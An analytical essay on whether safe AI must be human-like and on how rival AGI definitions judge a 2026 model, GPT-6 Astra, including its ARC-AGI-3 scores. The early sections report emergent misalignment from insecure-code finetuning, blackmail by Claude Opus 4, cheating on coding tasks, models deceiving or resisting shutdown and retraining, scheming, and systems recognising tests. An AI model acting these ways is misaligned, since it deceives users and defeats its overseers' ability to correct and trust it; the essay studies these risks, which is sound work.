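In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave people. This did not happen when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. People would also distrust a programmer who secretly sabotaged a customer's code, but not one who wrote the same code for a lesson, so the model seems to have generalised in a way people can understand. But this generalisation made it more dangerous. Human-like concepts may help people anticipate such results without preventing them.

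Yudkowsky and Soares cite other bad behaviour, including Claude Opus 4's blackmail and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on programming tasks, as evidence of alien drives, but people blackmail and cheat too. Carlsmith observes that when current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do so for reasons we can recognise, such as completing a task or staying helpful. He had not yet seen a worrying case of an AI going against people to pursue a truly strange long-term goal, though he thought this could change fast. The blackmail and cheating are therefore better evidence that AI can be unsafe than that its motives are alien.

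### Carlsmith's case for tolerating alien motives

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, doubts the first premise, but his argument does not depend on that doubt. Language models learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Evolution could not make early humans care about genetic fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it. Still, he finds it plausible that the motives of current AIs would look very strange if we understood them.

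Carlsmith mainly objects to the idea that an AI's motives must be exactly right. They might have to be if we wanted an AI to reshape the whole future according to its own values, since even a small error could have enormous effects. But he wants AI that follows instructions and rejects options such as deceiving its users or escaping their control. It would judge whether an action is acceptable, much as an honest person refuses to lie even if the lie would prevent five later ones.

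He compares this to recognising pictures of cats. An image-recognition program may use a strange concept of a cat, and carefully altered pictures may fool it but not a person. It can still be reliable on ordinary new pictures. The strangeness would probably matter more if someone asked it for the most cat-like picture possible, because the search would favour pictures that it wrongly rated as very cat-like.

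Carlsmith then imagines two AIs that behave equally honestly in training. One cares about honesty, and the other cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other situations. The second AI is not necessarily dangerous. Two honest people may also disagree about unusual cases, but we can still trust both not to steal.

Suppose honesty and schmonesty differ in 1% of new cases, and an AI faces 200 new cases in which it could do serious harm. The chance that they differ at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But if one in a thousand of these differences causes a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.2%. It is therefore much easier to show that an AI's motives differ from ours somewhere than to show that the difference will cause a catastrophe.

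This calculation treats the cases as random, which may be too optimistic. An AI trying hard to achieve a long-term goal could look for the plans that schmonesty permits and honesty forbids. Carlsmith accepts this problem, often called the "nearest unblocked neighbor". He also accepts that a restraint must have the right weight. A large enough gain will outweigh a restraint that is too weak, as in the example of the car, but one that is too strong may make the AI too cautious to be useful.

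Both problems would remain if the AI's motives were human-like. Carlsmith adds that, under the traditional argument for AI risk, even an AI with perfect values would take over, because power would help it achieve good ends too. People also resist death and brainwashing, and shutdown and retraining would be roughly equivalent to these for an AI with human-like motives. This is a reason to make a system less like a person if the goal is for it to accept correction.

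Even so, Carlsmith thinks alien motives make safety harder because their effects in new situations are harder to predict and because they could turn an AI into a schemer. He calls it "an extremely scary situation" if current methods produce such motives by default. If necessary, he would accept the risk with AIs of intermediate ability that people can still restrict and test, but he wants those AIs to help find a better approach before anyone builds superintelligence.

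Yudkowsky and Soares expect the good behaviour of current systems to be a poor guide to how a superintelligence would behave, because it would constantly face situations and options unlike anything in its training. Carlsmith replies that developers might be able to keep dangerous options away from an AI while they increase its ability, then train and test it again at its new level. Much of the disagreement is about how different the dangerous situations will be from the ones developers can safely create. Carlsmith's reply would be considerably weaker if a system could recognise the tests, since the dangerous options in them may have to be fake.

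### What a restriction to human methods would cost

Making AI human-like for safety could mean giving up solutions that people want. AlphaGo Zero beat a network of the same design that was better at predicting expert moves, so requiring it to play like an expert would have made it weaker. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected most developers to want systems with large advantages over people, and thought some of these advantages might require a very non-human design. Human-like AI could then lose out to more capable systems that might not be safe.

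Making an AI human-like would limit the solutions it could find mainly if it had to reason as people do. An AI could share our concept of harm, or have something like sympathy, and still multiply matrices by a method that nobody had found. Allowing it to use only concepts that people already have would also restrict it. A less restrictive rule would let it use any concept that it could teach to people. Researchers have taught some of AlphaZero's chess concepts to four grandmasters.

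Human-like reasoning is also more likely to be worth its disadvantages when people have few other ways to check an AI's work. Mathematicians lose little safety by accepting a strange proof if a computer can verify every step. But if an AI recommends a pension reform whose effects will take 30 years to appear, policymakers can't wait for the result before deciding, so an argument that an economist can follow is much more useful.

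Developers could try to give an AI human-like restraints while leaving its methods open, but the two are hard to separate completely. An AI told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might invent a better way to schedule operations, but it might also remove patients from the list in a way nobody had thought to forbid.

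## Do the terms give different verdicts on the same system?

In September 2026 people argued about whether OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI. They were mostly judging it on the same test results, and much of their disagreement came from using different definitions of AGI or not giving one.

### The claims about Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, greeted Astra's launch on 3 September with "welcome to the AGI era", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. He later said in an interview that people may look back on this period as when AGI was created, and that "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agreed. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

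TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was Huang's second announcement of AGI that year. TechRadar adds that he had recently called the term effectively meaningless, and that his post also called for bringing another 400,000 Nvidia chips online. Huang gains if customers believe him. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

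Marcus has used more than one standard. He co-authored a 2025 definition of AGI based on human mental abilities, but he answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed, where succeeding at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester, a consultancy, complains that several of the ten describe something closer to superintelligence.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, tried to settle the matter by collecting the tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition or test, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. It then compares each proposed test with the published results for Astra, though in several areas there were none. For Turing's imitation game, for instance, it cites only evidence from earlier GPT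 models.

The comparison also separates Astra from OpenAI's other systems. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem appeared within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model produced it, and Astra helped to formalize and check it. Someone who credits Astra with the solution is judging a group of systems, which may have broader abilities than any one of them.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, one expert said the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. Another said she could not judge Astra to be AGI because no definition is stable enough. That would be a reason to withhold a verdict on every system, however capable. The alternative is to apply each definition separately.

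### Doing people's work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition doesn't include how a system learns or reasons, so a non-human method would not count against a system.

"Most" is hard to apply because the result depends on whether physical work counts. Suppose 40% of an economy's wages pay for work that people can do entirely at a computer. A system that beat everyone at all of that work, but could not lay a brick or lift a patient, would fall short of "most". If we left out physical work, it would pass easily.

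The published scores don't show whether Astra meets the charter's definition. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. An ordinary employee might score higher or lower than 41.4%, so we can't tell whether that result is low. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) treats it as undecided whether current systems meet economic definitions until there is evidence of AI actually substituting for workers.

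OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This wording omits the charter's requirements of autonomy and of outperforming humans at economically valuable work. A system that answered questions very well but needed a person to direct every step could meet this description and fail the charter's definition, so "AGI as OpenAI defines it" is ambiguous.

### Google DeepMind's levels

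Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI* in 2023 to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. They rate performance and generality separately. The performance levels are:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
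- Virtuoso: at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

A system can reach any of these levels on a narrow task or on a wide range of non-physical tasks. AlphaZero is Superhuman but narrow. The 2023 paper placed ChatGPT at "Emerging AGI" and said no system had yet reached "Competent AGI", the level it described as closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI.

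"Levels of AGI" classifies systems by their capabilities, not their processes, so a system does not have to think or understand in a human way. The top level can include abilities that people lack, such as communicating with animals.

Astra must be at least an Emerging AGI, since ChatGPT was one in 2023. To be a Competent AGI, it would have to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The published results can't establish whether it does, because they cover too few tasks and often lack a comparison with skilled humans. Both sides of the September argument could therefore use this scale. People who call Astra an AGI can point out that it has clearly reached a level with "AGI" in its name, and those who disagree can reply that the term used to mean a higher level.

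### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define an AGI as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. They turn this into a score using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of data on how people's test results go together. Ten broad abilities count for 10% each, and 100% means AGI:

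| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

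On this definition, GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so Astra could gain no marks there by solving problems that GPT-5 could not. But a system that cannot store new memories can score at most 90%. The hearing tests include keeping time with a musical beat, so a machine could produce better mathematics than any living person and still not count as an AGI because it failed that test.

That is less absurd than it sounds, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure breadth and ask only for what well-educated people can commonly do. Under their definition, a system falls short if it lacks any of these abilities, and it gets no extra credit for exceeding the required level in others.

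The definition is also the one most likely to penalise a non-human method. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying abilities that people have, because a system might pass more general tests through "compensatory strategies". For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories might answer questions about last week's conversation perfectly by rereading the transcript each time, but it would still lack the ability being tested.

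The framework requires human kinds of ability, but its tests don't check how a system produces each answer, so they can't exclude every non-human method. For example, a model that adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit gets the same mark for arithmetic as one that carries the 1.

Hendrycks and colleagues use "AGI" in their title, say their definition is about "human-level AI", and write elsewhere that current systems lack abilities essential for "human-like general intelligence". All three terms are defensible for a test built from human abilities and scored against an educated adult. But a reader who saw only the headline score of 57% would not know that it measures resemblance to people as well as breadth.

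Psychologists also use "general intelligence" to mean the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI models. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40–60% typical for people. The factor explained less of the variation among later reasoning models, but there were only four of them.

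Some of this pattern exists because newer models are better at everything. The pattern also describes a group of models, so examining Astra alone cannot show that it has general intelligence in this sense, just as one person's test results cannot show that abilities are correlated in the population.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". This definition is about how a system learns something new, so its existing knowledge and skills do not count by themselves. More evidence about Astra bears on this definition than on any other.

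*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test made of small video games that the foundation's staff designed to resemble no existing game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions, not even about what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules that the player should have discovered earlier. In one maze-like game, the player faces guards first and then moving patrols.

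ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people need to complete each level. The baseline is the median among those who completed it. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels carry more weight, and a system that uses more actions than the baseline receives a quadratic penalty. If the baseline is 20 actions and an AI uses 40, it scores (20/40)² = 25% for that level.

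This makes 100% a hard score to reach. ARC Prize reports that people can solve every game, but no one person has to solve them all, and people also lose marks for finishing a level slowly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but a figure well below 100% is unsurprising under this scoring rule. The choice of human reference group matters as much here as it does for "human-level AI".

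### Why Astra has two scores

In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, sends the model's actions back to the game and controls what the model can remember between turns.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
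|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning between turns and condenses long histories so the model can continue from them, which is called compaction.

OpenAI had described the difference in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the test. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

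The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. It also corrects a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

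The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same interface. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and a system with good judgment about what to write down probably could.

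Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, however, compaction might look like a compensatory strategy. It lets a model continue from a summary of what happened, which is not obviously the same ability as forming a lasting memory. Compaction could therefore count against Astra under this definition, even though it makes the comparison with people fairer under the other.

### Was Astra's method human?

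At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games, but it says Astra has now passed human parity on this measure.

It played partly as a person would, by exploring, working out the rules and planning. But it also invented a compressed notation for each game, with entries for the lengths of moving parts or the order in which to change them. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a small library of programs for the maze game, including ones for navigating, fighting and predicting patrols. A human player would be unlikely to write such programs, and ARC Prize's testers had no means to.

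ARC Prize's scoring penalises only one sort of non-human method, blindly trying thousands of moves in the game, which gets a very low score. A system can consider thousands of moves before making one without losing points, because reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. This rule would allow Deep Blue's way of playing chess, since it searched millions of positions before making each move.

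The foundation calls its choice to measure efficiency by actions alone an "opinionated decision". Measuring by cost gives a different verdict. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before small bonuses for completing one, so Astra was about 27 times less cost-efficient than a person. Computing costs may well fall, but whether a system performs "as efficiently as a human" still depends on which resource is measured.

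Practice might also have raised the score. ARC Prize suspected that it had helped models on its two earlier tests, after Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' colour code in its reasoning although the code wasn't in the prompt. Most of ARC-AGI-3's games are not public, which makes them harder to memorise, but models could still be trained on similar ones.

On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt praised Astra as the best model his organisation had ever tested. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It had said from the beginning that a perfect score on its games would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world is more open-ended. This is consistent with its definition of AGI, which covers any skill a human can acquire. Astra has learned one family of games as efficiently as humans do, but it may or may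 not learn to run a kitchen or mediate a divorce that efficiently.

### Had AGI already arrived?

Some researchers thought the question was out of date before Astra appeared. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence.

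Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by sufficient breadth and depth of ability. They reject four further requirements: perfection, mastery of every possible task, similarity to people, and superintelligence. No human is perfect or competent at everything, so demanding this of a machine would be inconsistent. They judge machines by behaviour, as we judge people, and cite a version of the Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

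They also answer the objection that the intelligence of these systems is alien, arguing that an intelligence may have unfamiliar strengths and weaknesses and still be general. This clearly separates "human-level" from "human-like". On their account, a non-human solution would not count against a system and might even count in its favour.

Critics replied that a system can approximate human answers statistically without having general intelligence, so how it produces the answers matters. Their case would be stronger if they named a task on which such a system performs differently from a generally intelligent one. Without one, two systems could behave identically on every task and still get opposite verdicts.

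Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, does identify a difference. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet, and should learn and reason much better than a person who has read more. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and lacked a creative spark. Bach's objection is about learning, while Goertzel's seems to be partly about results, so they could change their minds for different reasons.

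### Other names for the goal

Several writers avoid "AGI" by naming a more specific milestone:

- "Powerful AI" is the term that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used in a 2024 essay. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks through the tools available to a remote worker. Developers could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.
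- "Transformative AI" is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky popularised it in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.
- "High-level machine intelligence", the term from expert surveys, covers every task and takes cost into account.

"Powerful AI" includes speed and copying, which "human-level AI" leaves out. "Transformative AI" describes an effect on society, so a test score alone can't show whether a system qualifies. A narrow system could qualify if it changed society enough, and a very general one might not if nobody used it.

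More careful wording does not guarantee agreement. In the survey results that Aguilera Briones cites, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but gave the full automation of labour the same chance only by 2116. The first milestone is about tasks and the second about occupations, but occupations consist largely of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that respondents were reacting to the wording. The survey also predates Astra, so neither date is a good guide to what researchers expect now.

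The table applies the definitions to Astra. "Untested" means that the published results do not decide the matter.

| Definition or term | What it requires | Does Astra qualify? | Does a non-human method count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Untested | No |
| *Levels of AGI* | For "Competent AGI", matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | "Emerging": yes. "Competent": untested | No |
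| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten human abilities | Untested; GPT-5 scored 57% | Yes, if it bypasses the ability |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people | Yes for one family of games; otherwise untested | Only if it takes more actions |
| Chen and his colleagues | Sufficient breadth and depth | Probably; they accepted earlier models | No |
| Powerful AI | Exceeding Nobel winners in most relevant fields, and working alone for long periods | Untested | No |
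| Transformative AI | Changing society as much as the industrial revolution did | Too early to say | No |
| High-level machine intelligence | Doing every task better and more cheaply than workers | No, since many tasks are physical | No |

Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise with evidence from 2024 and 2025, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on performance supported it. One person chose the definitions and scored them, so someone else needs to repeat the exercise independently. But its main point, that these definitions measure different quantities, still holds after Astra's arrival. A better system may score higher on one definition without settling whether it meets another.

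Most definitions in the table disregard method, so whether Astra solves problems as people do is largely irrelevant to them. People who disagree about its status under these definitions mostly disagree about how broad, how good or how efficient it must be. An older definition would take method into account. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, quotes Pennachin and Goertzel's description of a program that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings", and no benchmark result would show that Astra has worries.

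### Has "AGI" stopped being useful?

Toner argued in 2026, before Astra's release, that it was time to give up the term "AGI". She compares AGI to a cloud, a spread of related ideas that looks like a single object from far away. When AI could only filter spam or read postcodes, "AGI" indicated a clear enough direction, and the differences between definitions didn't matter. AI is now inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'.

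AI's abilities have developed unevenly, so systems may meet the various definitions many years apart. Toner imagines three people discussing AGI. One means a chatbot with tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain. They may not notice that they mean different things.

She would choose a replacement for the term based on what the speaker means. Someone who expects a sudden change should name the milestone that would cause it. For example, fully automated AI research might lead to very fast progress, AI as adaptable as people might cause massive job losses, and AI that could supply its own energy and chips could do without people. Someone who means only that AI can get much better could say that, or say "superintelligence", which is also vague but still far enough away to indicate a direction.

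In reply to this kind of argument, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has said that a goal can be coherent even if it becomes vague as we approach it. Fluency in Spanish is a goal like this. It is meaningful and people achieve it, even though teachers may disagree about whether a particular student is fluent, most often when the student is nearly there.

Irving's point implies that AGI can exist as a goal despite the dispute over Astra. A system that met every definition in the table would be an AGI, whatever we say about systems that meet two or three. Toner can accept this, because her complaint is about communication. A term can refer to a sensible goal and still mislead people who have to decide whether a particular system has reached it.

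### When a contract uses the word

For several years, that decision could have been worth billions of dollars to OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft's licence originally covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board had the authority to decide when the company had reached AGI, so the board could have ended Microsoft's access to new systems by applying a definition from OpenAI's charter.

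The news site The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial threshold for AGI: systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This is easier to check than whether a system can do "most economically valuable work", but it measures profit rather than ability. A narrow program that was extraordinarily good at trading shares might qualify, while a system with every human ability might not if competitors drove its price close to its cost.

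Aguilera Briones argues that we should ask who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change it. By that standard, the original arrangement was poor because OpenAI had written the definition, would judge whether its own systems met it, and stood to gain from deciding that they did. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include systems developed after AGI.

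The panel would have faced the same choice of definitions as everyone else, with far more money depending on it. In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again, so that OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Brockman said five months later that he thought AGI had arrived, but how long OpenAI had to pay no longer depended on whether he was right.
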